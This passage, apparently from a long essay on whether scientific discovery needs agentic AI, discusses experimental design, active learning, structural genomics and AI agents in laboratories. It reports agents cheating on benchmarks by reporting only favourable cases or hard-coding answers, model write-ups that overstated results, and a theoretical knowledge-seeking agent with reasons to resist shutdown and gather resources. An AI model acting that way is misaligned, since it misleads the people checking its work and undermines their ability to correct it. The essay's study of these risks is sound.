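Protein structure prediction also has several scores, but they usually rank structures the same way because nearly every user wants the atoms in the right places. Users of cell models want different things. A chemist looking for a drug target may need only a ranking of genes, while a toxicologist needs to know how large an effect will be, and a false alarm may be a much bigger problem for one of them than for the other. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that considers the dispute over deep learning unresolved, recommends choosing measures to fit the intended use.

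Genentech (2026) did this with AssayBench, which draws on 1,920 published experiments. Models rank genes by how strongly altering each one affects an outcome biologists care about, instead of predicting the activity of thousands of genes. General-purpose language models did better than models built for biology, but all scored far below the estimated ceiling.

Jessica Theodoris, who led the work on Geneformer, argues that comparisons with simple methods miss cell models' ability to suggest directions no human had thought of, according to Infobae. Geneformer identified genes that might help treat heart disease, and experiments on heart cells supported the idea. A model could make useful suggestions like this and still have a poor average error. For a fair test, laboratories would need to follow up suggestions from Geneformer and from a simple method, without knowing which was which, and count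 how many worked.

More measurements can improve a model on whichever score its developers choose, as they probably did for Illumina. But they cannot settle whether a model that finds every changed gene and adds hundreds of false ones is better than a more cautious one. Liu and colleagues needed only existing data and some algebra to show that a score was bad. To choose a good one, developers must decide what the prediction is for, then run experiments to check that higher scores lead to better decisions in the laboratory.

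## What choosing experiments adds to a fixed archive

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that cell models gained more from data on a modest number of experiments than from millions of undisturbed cells. Running experiments has two separate advantages over using an archive of observations. The first is intervention, setting a variable to a chosen value instead of recording the value it already has. The second is adaptivity, choosing each experiment in light of earlier results. A laboratory can have either without the other, and only adaptivity requires anyone to respond to the results.

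### Two explanations for the same cells

Suppose two genes, X and Y, are each active in half of a tissue's cells, and in 80% of the cells they are either both active or both inactive. One biologist thinks X drives Y, and another thinks Y drives X.

| | If X drives Y | If Y drives X |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 40% of cells | 40% of cells |
| Both inactive | 40% | 40% |
| Only X active | 10% | 10% |
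| Only Y active | 10% | 10% |
| Y active after someone forces X on | 80% | 50% |

The first four rows contain everything observation can show about the two genes, and both explanations predict the same numbers, so observing a hundred million more cells would not favour either one. Forcing X on distinguishes them, because Y will rise to 80% if X drives it and stay at 50% if it doesn't. A hundred treated cells are enough to tell 80% from 50% quite reliably.

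*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) expresses this difference with two probabilities, P(Y | X = 1) and P(Y | do(X = 1)). The first is how often Y is active in cells where X happened to be active, which is 80% under both explanations. The second is how often Y is active after someone switches X on.

A larger network doesn't solve the problem. Xia, Lee and colleagues proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) that for almost every system of causes, networks can reproduce the observations perfectly and still predict different effects from the same intervention. Developers have to add assumptions, such as which variables can affect which.

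With the right assumptions, observations can sometimes reveal which of two variables causes the other. Suppose altitude determines a weather station's average temperature, apart from random variation unrelated to altitude. If a statistician fits the relationship backwards, predicting altitude from temperature, the leftover errors will usually depend on temperature, a sign that the direction is wrong. Mooij and colleagues tried such methods on 100 real pairs of variables. One of the best methods got 63% right, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes it a weak substitute for an experiment, and it also assumes that no hidden third variable is driving both.

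AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast didn't face this difficulty. A forecaster wants to know what the weather will do if nobody interferes, and past weather is good evidence of that. To learn what cloud seeding would do, the forecaster would need an experiment or a trustworthy physical model.

### Lists of interventions fixed in advance

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables, when each experiment can randomise many variables at once and leave the rest alone.

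For eight genes, their method amounts to numbering the genes from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111). The first experiment randomises every gene whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of genes, at least one experiment randomises one and leaves the other free to respond. All three experiments randomise gene 111, which hides whatever normally affects it, so the biologist adds a fourth round that only observes the genes.

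In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no smaller number will do. For 1,024 genes that is 11 experiments. If biologists can randomise only one gene at a time, they need N − 1, or 1,023, and in the worst case even adapting to the results doesn't reduce the number. If they can randomise up to k genes at a time, with k less than half of N, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

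which comes to 191 for 1,024 genes and a limit of 16.

None of the experiments in the binary scheme depends on an earlier result, so a biologist could list them all in advance and have technicians run them at the same time. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) gives a fast algorithm for finding a sufficient set of interventions to list.

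The counts rest on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment includes enough samples to remove statistical doubt, that there are no feedback loops and that no hidden variable drives two of the measured ones. Genes regulate one another in loops, so biologists can't apply the numbers directly. For cases with hidden causes, the three researchers conjectured that 2 log₂(N) experiments would be enough, or 20 for the 1,024 genes. Still, the result undermines one premise of the agent claim, that no list of experiments drawn up in advance would be enough.

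### Ten tests instead of a thousand

Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results helps most when each result narrows down where to look next. Suppose a compound harms cells above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a toxicologist wants to find that dose to within 1 milligram. If she tests n doses at random, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold will typically be about 1,000/n milligrams from it, so she needs on the order of 1,000 tests. She needs about as many if she tests evenly spaced doses chosen in advance.

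She can do far better by bisection. She tests 500 milligrams first, then 250 if that dose harms the cells or 750 if it doesn't, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests the range is 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under 1 milligram. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives the general rule for this kind of problem: the learner needs about 1/ε random examples, or log(1/ε) chosen ones, where ε is the error it will accept. For an error of one in a million, that is about a million labels for random examples and about 20 for chosen ones.

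The toxicologist can instead run nine evenly spaced tests at a time. Each round divides the remaining range by ten, so three rounds and 27 tests are enough. She uses 17 more tests than with bisection but waits for results three times instead of ten.

Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, found a similar trade-off for interventions. Suppose 1,000 genes form a chain, and biologists know the links but not their directions. If observations have ruled out any gene with two drivers, influence must start at one gene and run outwards. Forcing a gene on then affects only the neighbours farther from the source, so biologists can find the source by bisection, with about ten interventions. A fixed list of single-gene interventions would have to include at least one gene from every linked pair, which takes at least 500 genes. If biologists can randomise many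 genes at once, however, they don't need to choose each experiment based on earlier results, because one experiment that randomises every second gene settles all 999 directions.

When biologists can intervene on only one gene at a time but have several rounds, the worst-case number of interventions for this chain grows roughly as r × n^(1/r), where r is the number of rounds and is at most about log n. Ignoring constant factors, n = 1,000 gives 1,000 interventions for one round, 63 for two and 30 for three. Most of the saving comes from the second and third rounds, and a human team can easily look at its results two or three times.

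### Where choosing gains little

Bisection works because every test rules out half the possibilities. Dasgupta also describes problems where no such test exists. Suppose the compound works only within a window 1 milligram wide, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A test at 500 milligrams will almost certainly show no effect, which rules out only one possible window in a thousand and doesn't show whether to go higher or lower. To have an even chance of finding the window, the toxicologist must test about half of the possible places, in any order. If the window is 100 milligrams wide, about ten random tests should hit it, and she can then find both edges by bisection.

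Finding the one active compound among a thousand unrelated ones is a similar problem, but testing compounds in mixtures can make it easy. If chemists can mix many compounds in one tube without interference, they can number the compounds in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, containing every compound with a 1 in that position. The mixtures that show activity reveal which digits of the active compound's number are 1. These mixtures are also fixed in advance, so the saving comes entirely from a better measurement, not from choosing tests based on earlier results.

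Noise reduces the benefit too. Dasgupta reports in *Two faces of active learning* that when even the best available rule makes errors at rate ν, an active learner may need on the order of ν²/ε² labels to come within ε of that rule, compared with ν/ε² when examples are chosen at random. With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, that is about 100 labels instead of 1,000, a tenfold saving rather than an exponential one. Hanneke has since proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, that every class of rules allows some saving when labels are noisy, at least in the leading term of the number of labels needed.

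A bad rule for choosing experiments can also permanently limit a learner's accuracy. Always measuring the liquid whose boiling point is least certain can have this effect. Dasgupta gives an example in which a learner that always picks the least certain case never examines a group that makes up 5% of the data, because the first few random labels left it wrongly certain about that group. Its error rate settles at 5% however many labels it gets, although a simple classifier with an error rate of 2.5% was available. Learners can avoid this problem by keeping track of every classifier that still fits the data, not just the best one so far.

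Results on real data are more modest than the dose example suggests. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers on a limited number of labels. Active learning, or choosing which images to label, improved accuracy by only 1 to 4% over picking them at random. Training on altered copies of the images, or starting from a network already trained on other images, improved it by up to 60%. Active learning still helped a little when added to these methods. Labeling photographs is a poor model of laboratory experiments, which may cost thousands of dollars each, but these results are a reason not to assume that choice matters more than prior knowledge.

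### Scoring an experiment before running it

The examples so far have a common measure. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain how to calculate what an experiment should teach before anyone runs it. If θ is the unknown fact, x an experiment and y its result, the expected information gain is

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | x, y)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty now, and the second is the average uncertainty after the experiment, weighted by how likely each result is.

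Suppose the two explanations for genes X and Y are equally likely, so H(θ) is 1 bit. Looking at one more undisturbed cell has an expected gain of zero, because both explanations give any particular result the same probability. If the biologist instead forces X on in one cell and checks Y, the chance that Y is active is 80% under one explanation and 50% under the other, or 65% on average.

- If Y is active, the probability that X drives Y rises to 0.40/0.65, or about 62%, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.961 bits.
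- If Y is inactive, the probability falls to 0.10/0.35, or about 29%, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.863 bits.

The average is 0.65 × 0.961 + 0.35 × 0.863, or 0.927 bits, so the expected gain from one treated cell is 0.073 bits. A hundred treated cells give almost the whole bit.

The same formula explains why bisection works and why the narrow window is hard to find. Locating one dose among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A test at the midpoint yields 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. But a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the window yields only about 0.011 bits.

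### How much planning the choice takes

A program that recalculates the expected information gain (EIG) of every available experiment after each result and picks the highest is an agent, but its goal is narrow. It ranks experiments by their expected effect on an estimate, not on the world, and its goal doesn't extend beyond the next result. The program can also present its ranking to a technician, who decides whether to run the experiment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a non-agentic AI for science that would help design experiments in this advisory way.

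Rainforth and colleagues call the one-step method greedy and myopic, because the best next experiment may leave the experimenter badly placed for later ones. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, simulated a vehicle searching for the source of a drifting contaminant. The vehicle could take two measurements, and long moves were penalized. The greedy program generally sent the vehicle left, where most of the plume was, and the vehicle then had to follow the plume when the wind blew it to the right. A program that planned both measurements together took the wind into account.

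In a related simulation without the penalty for movement, *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) reports an average score of 0.615 for a planner and 0.552 for the greedy method. A plan fixed in advance started in roughly the same direction as the planner, while the greedy method went the opposite way. A fixed list of experiments can therefore take later experiments into account even when a rule that adapts at every step does not.

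| Method | Uses earlier results | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | No | The whole list, if someone designs it together |
| Bisection or one-step EIG | Yes | One experiment |
| Planned sequence | Yes | A set number of experiments |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Yes | Its whole lifetime |

The last row describes a theoretical design. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes one version, an agent that maximises the expected information gain about its entire environment over its lifetime. The formula is the same kind as the toxicologist's, but applying it to an unlimited question over such a long horizon could be dangerous. The agent would have a reason to resist being switched off, which would lose it information, and to seek a bigger laboratory, which could help it learn more.

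A program's form may not show how far ahead its choices are planned. Rainforth and colleagues describe a network that takes the results so far and returns the next experiment in a single pass, much like a non-agentic predictor. But its developers train it to maximise the information from the whole series of experiments, so its suggestions reflect planning done during training.

General-purpose AI models are also getting better at choosing experiments, without necessarily using an explicit formula. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing the models' experiments needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Each problem was fixed, so the results are evidence of skill at answering a given question but don't show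 whether the models can find questions themselves.

### Experiments that are not on the menu

A program can compare experiments only if someone has listed them and supplied a model of their possible results. A program that scores only the next step also undervalues preparation. For example, breeding mice with two altered genes takes several generations, and the early crosses reveal nothing about the biologist's question. The program gives each cross an expected information gain (EIG) of zero and ranks it below any minor measurement with an EIG of 0.01 bits. A program that plans several steps ahead could avoid this problem. Alternatively, the biologist could list the breeding and the final experiment as a single expensive experiment, which the one-step program can score correctly.

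New instruments are harder to handle this way. The chemists' mixtures reduced hundreds of tests to ten, but a program choosing among single-compound tests would never have suggested mixing. Somebody had to think of it, check that the compounds didn't interfere with each other and work out how to read the results. Comparable work on a new kind of microscope could take years and include many failed prototypes. This is the strongest case for an experimenter that can plan over long periods, though human engineers already do this.

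Longer planning over the same set of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem of revising the question. Rainforth and colleagues warn that adaptive design can fail badly when every hypothesis in the program is wrong. For example, a program that assumes a response changes linearly with dose will always test the lowest and highest doses, because those are the most informative under that assumption. It will never test the middle doses, even if the response peaks there.

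The two-gene example can fail in the same way. Suppose a third gene drives both X and Y, but the program compares only the original two explanations. The biologist forces X on in 100 cells, and Y is active in 50 of them. The program then calculates odds of about 5 billion to one that Y drives X. Forcing Y on would expose the mistake, because X would stay active in 50% of cells instead of rising to 80%. But the program already assigns almost all the probability to Y driving X, so it calculates an expected information gain of practically zero for this experiment.

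## Who gathers the missing data: planned campaigns, closed loops and agents

Structural biology is a counterexample to the agent claim, which implies that a field without enough data must wait for an AI to choose its experiments. From about 2000, governments paid laboratories to measure thousands of protein structures that nobody needed for a particular study, and AlphaFold 2 later trained on them. Automated laboratories and AI agents have since started choosing experiments too, but it is harder to judge how much their choices add.

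### Structural genomics

In the 1990s, machines began sequencing genes far faster than biologists could determine the structures of the proteins those genes encode. Several governments responded with structural genomics programmes. Planners grouped proteins into families by sequence and aimed to determine at least one structure in each family that had none, so that software could model the other members by analogy.

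The pilot phase of the American Protein Structure Initiative cost 270 million dollars and produced 1,200 structures, according to Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. That is 225,000 dollars per structure, but the phase was mainly meant to develop better methods. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost of the programme's high-throughput work at 66,000 to 138,000 dollars per structure. Fewer than 3% of the proteins the programme selected led to a structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), because a protein can fail at any step, from producing it in a host cell to purifying it and measuring it. PDB-101's *Structural Biology Highlights* puts the programme's total output at nearly 7,000 structures between 2000 and 2015, while Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, put it at more than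 9,400.

Japan's Protein 3000 project aimed for 3,000 protein structures in five years and produced 3,199. It was the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and it was criticized in the scientific press. In the United States, many critics wanted the money to go to small laboratories with specific questions. In *The evolution of structural genomics*, Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) argue that the Japanese project's critics judged it too soon. They point out that deep learning later depended on the PDB's broad coverage of protein families, which structural genomics had set out to provide.

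Daron Standley worked at the Japanese branch of the PDB during the project, so his verdict is not neutral, but the OpenFold experiments support it. Structural genomics programmes worldwide measured over 14,000 structures, only about a tenth as many as AlphaFold 2 trained on. But they chose proteins for variety, which mattered more than quantity when Ahdritz and colleagues retrained the network. In its first seven years, the American programme supplied about 40% of the novel structures in the PDB. Training OpenFold on the structural genomics structures alone would show how much a planned campaign could have achieved without the rest of the archive.

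One of the Japanese structures shows why measuring proteins without a hypothesis can help. The protein, VPA0982, had no known function, so an experimenter who measured only interesting proteins would probably have skipped it. In 2008 Standley was trying to model part of a human protein, Zc3h12a, that other researchers had linked to severe inflammation in mice. VPA0982 was a weak match, but the amino acids the two proteins shared formed a cluster, and VPA0982's overall shape resembled that of a family of enzymes that cut RNA. Laboratory tests confirmed that Zc3h12a also cuts RNA.

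The programmes did adapt to their results. The centres logged their failures in shared databases and used these records to choose later targets and improve their methods. But people made these adjustments, and didn't need to do so after every experiment.

### OpenBind

OpenBind, the British project that publishes protein–ligand structures, is a planned campaign to gather data that AI needs. Frank von Delft, one of its leaders, said at the launch that experimenters had until then generated data as a by-product of answering their own questions. Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* (2025) announced up to £8 million in government funding and a goal of more than 500,000 structures in five years. About 25,000 were publicly available at the time, according to the University of Oxford.

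Diamond is Britain's national synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Researchers grow many crystals of one protein, soak each in a different compound and use the X-rays to see where the compound has bound. They have to work out how to produce and crystallise the protein only once, so each further structure takes much less work. Robots can also soak the crystals in unpurified reaction mixtures, so chemists don't have to purify every compound first.

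OpenBind needs about 1,900 structures a week to reach 500,000 in five years. Couteiral gives a similar figure, a couple of thousand a week at full scale. So far the project has been much slower. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) reports that the first release, in May 2026, contained 800 measurements made in seven months. That is about 27 a week. *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) gives a more detailed count of 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of the compounds. Colbert reports another 717 structures in August. Together, the two releases amount to about 0.3% of the goal.

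The government's eight million pounds would come to 16 pounds for each of 500,000 structures, which is too little to be the full cost, and the money was for OpenBind's foundation phase. Couteiral considers OpenBind one of the more promising efforts to fill the gap, but warns that consortia often fade when interest or grant money runs out.

The choice of proteins may matter as much as the pace. The first two releases cover only a few proteins, including the polymerases on which OpenBind-0 did badly. Hundreds of thousands of structures of a few proteins would probably help less than a smaller but more varied set. OpenBind plans to add many more targets, including some relevant to malaria and cancer. LIGAND-AI, another open project, aims to cover many proteins from the start. It has more than 60 million euros to study how molecules bind to thousands of human proteins over five years, according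 to Abcam (2026), one of its 18 partners.

No AI agent runs either campaign. Fergus Imrie of OpenBind expects AI models to help guide its future experiments, but this doesn't require an agent, because researchers can use a model's predictions to decide what to test.

### Laboratories that choose the next test

In a closed-loop laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. The clearest comparison of this approach with a fixed plan comes from BEAR, which Aldair Gongora, Keith Brown and colleagues built at Boston University and described in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (2020). BEAR prints small plastic structures, crushes them and measures how much energy they absorb. Each structure has two plates joined by hollow struts, and four numbers describe its shape, including the number of struts and how far they twist.

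A statistical model predicts how much energy each untested design would absorb and how uncertain that prediction is. One common way to pick the next design is to calculate its expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f_best)]

Here f(x) is the unknown result for design x, and f_best is the best result so far. Suppose the best design absorbs 10 joules. Design A will almost certainly absorb 10.5, so its expected improvement is 0.5. Design B is equally likely to absorb 5 or 13. Its average is 9, but its expected improvement is (0 + 3)/2, or 1.5, so under the rule, B is the next design to test.

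For comparison, the team tested 600 evenly spaced designs three times each, for a total of 1,800 tests. BEAR found high-performing designs in a little over 30 tests, almost 60 times fewer. However, a full grid is wasteful because it includes many tests in areas where every design is poor. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), a later review by Brown and other colleagues, covered many such comparisons and found a median reduction of about sixfold.

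Ross King's group had reported a similar test in *Nature* in 2004, with a robot that worked out what yeast genes do. It grew strains that each lacked one gene and tested which nutrients restored their growth. The software chose experiments by their price and by how many rival hypotheses they were likely to eliminate. Choosing experiments at random cost about 100 times as much to reach the same accuracy, while always choosing the cheapest remaining experiment cost only three times as much. Most of the saving therefore came from doing the cheapest experiments first, and a price list would have been enough to plan that order in advance.

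The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has the harder task of making inorganic materials that exist only as computer predictions. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses generates up to five recipes. If none gives a good yield, an active-learning program generates more, based on the reactions seen so far and DFT energies.

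In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Recipes learned from earlier chemists' published work were enough for 35 of the 41, and only the other six needed active learning.

Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues then re-examined the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. Its software had identified the products by fitting calculated X-ray patterns to the measured ones, and many of the fits were poor. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known disordered materials, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous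 laboratory could do.

The A-Lab showed that robots can run inorganic syntheses around the clock with little human help. But its software decided whether to try another recipe based on its own analysis of each product, so it would stop too early whenever it misidentified a known material as the target. A system that chooses experiments needs a reliable score at least as much as one that only makes predictions, because a bad score also distorts its choice of later experiments.

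A closed loop can also build an archive. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University 20 million dollars for a laboratory that will make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, an AI will design candidates, and automated equipment will test them and return the results to the AI. The grant works out at about 67 dollars a protein, though researchers will learn much less from each test than they would from a measured structure.

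### Language models that propose experiments

BEAR and the A-Lab choose from options that people have defined, but a language model can read the literature and propose an experiment nobody has listed. The non-profit FutureHouse tried this with Robin, a group of AI agents that Ali Ghareeb and colleagues introduced in May 2025. The researchers asked it to suggest treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

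Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. Human researchers tested ten of them on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the data, picked one that worked and proposed measuring its effect on gene activity. It then suggested a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. The result is promising, but an effect in cultured cells doesn't show that the drug would work in patients.

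At Stanford, Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues asked a team of language-model agents to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents held meetings and worked out a procedure that combined a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold and an older physics-based program. The human researcher wrote about 1% of the words in these meetings. People then made and tested 92 designs, and two bound better to recent variants. The agents still relied on non-agentic predictors to evaluate the proteins.

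The largest number of experiments comes from a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein fell by about 40% compared with the previous best method. People handled the reagents and improved the laboratory protocol. The project made real progress on a useful problem, but only for one protein. Like BEAR's search for the toughest structure, it looked for the best mixture under a clear score, so a statistical rule might have done well too.

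Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that people's role in such research can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That fits the Stanford discussions quite well, but it leaves out the laboratory work, which people did by hand for Robin and for the nanobodies. Bisht and colleagues stress how much else people contributed, noting that in examples such as Robin, human researchers specified the problem, provided the data set and defined success.

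None of these projects demonstrates the long-range planning that would make a goal-directed AI necessary. Robin went through two rounds of drug tests, the nanobody agents submitted one batch of designs, and GPT-5 had six rounds. Human scientists could have reviewed the results between rounds without slowing the work much. Robin mainly connected ideas from the literature, and a system that only answers questions could have suggested the same experiments to a person.

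### The search for a CRISPR-like system

Agents can also search existing data for discoveries. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. As of early October, the new system's function was unknown.

Credit for the result is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

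Even if Anthropic's account is right, the search is weak evidence for the agent claim. The agents worked with sequences that people had already collected, so they did not fill a gap in the data. Someone will have to run experiments to find out what the enzymes do. And if Mestre is right that the Copenhagen team had made the same finding, people didn't need 950 agents to make it, though the agents may have been much faster.

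### Agents and experts in AI research

The most careful comparisons between agents and people come from AI research, where experiments are programs that produce results within minutes or hours. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight research problems. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the comparison was about how well people and AI chose experiments and drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. This is strong evidence that an AI can choose experiments better than experts when somebody has set the question and the results are quick and reliable.

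Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

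The two results are compatible, because a researcher can be excellent at choosing the next test and still not think of a new method.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could improve scientific predictors. They gave four agents 20 published benchmarks from fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy, with eight processors and 12 hours for each attempt. At least one agent beat the published best on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by an average of 10.4%. On a model of electricity grids, it cut the error by 64%, partly by adding a version of the benchmark's own error measure to the training loss. On a benchmark for the effects of protein mutations, the best gain was 1.1%.

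Most of the gains came from standard engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or using a larger network. Changes based on an understanding of the scientific problem were rare. When Zhong and colleagues added instructions for generating ideas and managing experiments, Opus's average gain rose to 20.1% and the agents proposed more varied changes. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures probably underestimate what agents can do now.

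A pilot study showed how much the agents depended on good scoring. Given the original data and code for 12 tasks, they cheated badly on five, for example by reporting only favourable cases or by writing the final answers into the program. Zhong and colleagues then hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring, and their auditors found no further cheating. Only 10 of the 497 candidate benchmarks from one conference met the team's requirements. Using agents in a field that lacks a clear score doesn't create one, and may make the lack more harmful.

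### Slow feedback and missing knowledge

An agent gets far fewer chances to learn from laboratory experiments than from running programs. In *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom* (Buntz, 2026), Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-engineering company Cradle, says that an experiment costs hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks to months to return a result. An agent that waits three weeks for each result could respond to 17 in a year, compared with about 105,000 for an agent that gets a result from a program every five minutes.

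Automation helps mostly by making each round of experiments bigger. Ginkgo's equipment ran thousands of reactions at a time for GPT-5, but in only six rounds. When results arrive every few weeks, people have time to choose the next experiments themselves, which weakens the case that only an AI can do it.

Feedback from biology is also less reliable. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) describe it as sparse, delayed and noisy, with each test only partly informative. They envisage scientists choosing the experiments while the AI reviews hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to which result.

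Bisht and colleagues doubt that today's agents can make discoveries in the natural sciences on their own, and argue that making them bigger would not be enough. They give four main reasons, using the search for a solid battery electrolyte as their example.

1. Agents inherit the choice of problem from people, who tend to pick what is easy to measure. A system can optimise how well an electrolyte conducts ions, but somebody must first decide whether conduction or ease of manufacture is the more urgent problem.
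2. Language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failures and much practical knowledge. A chemist may know that a published recipe often produces impurities, or that several laboratories have quietly given up on a material.
3. Developers train models towards answers that people prefer, which makes their ideas more alike. In an experiment with 12 leading models, Bisht and colleagues found that the models' hypotheses converged.
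4. Most scientific benchmarks score a single prediction, so they don't test whether an agent can carry an investigation through and change its mind when a result contradicts it.

The second reason is persuasive, but it concerns missing data as much as agents. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on failed, previously unpublished attempts to make crystals. The model chose conditions for new syntheses better than experienced chemists did. A predictor was enough in that case once somebody had supplied data on the failed attempts. The first reason is a weaker objection to agents in general, since many human researchers also work on problems that others chose for them.

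Bisht and colleagues accept that AI scientists may become possible with different designs, such as systems that train against scientific simulations and keep a lasting record of their beliefs. Even if their argument is right, it shows only that today's agents are not sufficient for autonomous discovery. It leaves open whether some discoveries will eventually require agents.

### What laboratories measured after AlphaFold 2

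If people keep using predictors to help choose experiments, the predictors may influence which data people collect. A Google and MIT study described by DeepTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection as the main bottleneck in their work, and over 40% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Nearly half said AI was leading them towards incremental problems with plenty of data and clear ways to judge success.

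Mohnen and Gans looked for a similar effect in what structural biologists did. They followed about 530,000 proteins, fewer than 5% of which had a measured structure before AlphaFold 2. They compared proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence with those it predicts poorly, before and after its release. Suppose laboratories deposited 100 structures a year for each group before the release, and afterwards 155 a year for the well-predicted group and 110 for the other. The poorly predicted group shows how deposits would probably have changed without AlphaFold 2, so the estimated effect would be a 41% increase (155/110).

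That was the actual estimate for proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently along their whole length. The number of further structures of proteins already in the PDB rose by 64%. First structures of new proteins did not increase, and the new proteins that laboratories did measure were more often close relatives of proteins with known structures. Well-predicted proteins differ from others in many ways, such as how many relatives they have, and these differences could have affected research even without AlphaFold 2. Mohnen and Gans adjusted for the differences they could measure but could not assign good predictions at random.

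Their explanation is that a prediction replaces some experiments and makes others easier. Once AlphaFold 2 has predicted a protein's basic shape, biologists gain less from measuring it. But the predicted shape helps them interpret measurements of the same protein in another conformation or with a drug attached. Structures of both these kinds became more common. Co-folding models lack such data, so the shift was partly useful for AI as well as for biology.

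The drawback was less variety, as laboratories deposited fewer structures from unexplored protein families and fewer with new folds. Such a structure may be of little use to the laboratory that measures it but very useful to whoever trains the next model, so laboratories left to themselves will tend to measure too few. The Protein Structure Initiative paid for this kind of structure, but it ended in 2015.

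## Whether dependence on data defeats the counterexample

AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on people who measured proteins and decided what to predict. Whether it is still a counterexample depends on the exact view it is supposed to refute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a weaker view than their critics often assume.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on planning

In the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky described consequentialist cognition as a search for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. In symbols, the search looks for

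a* = argmax S(R(a))

where a is a possible action, R(a) is what would happen if somebody took it, and S is the score of that result. A chemist who wants a cheap solvent might consider 50 recipes, work out what each would produce and pick the best. A predictor can supply R without doing the picking.

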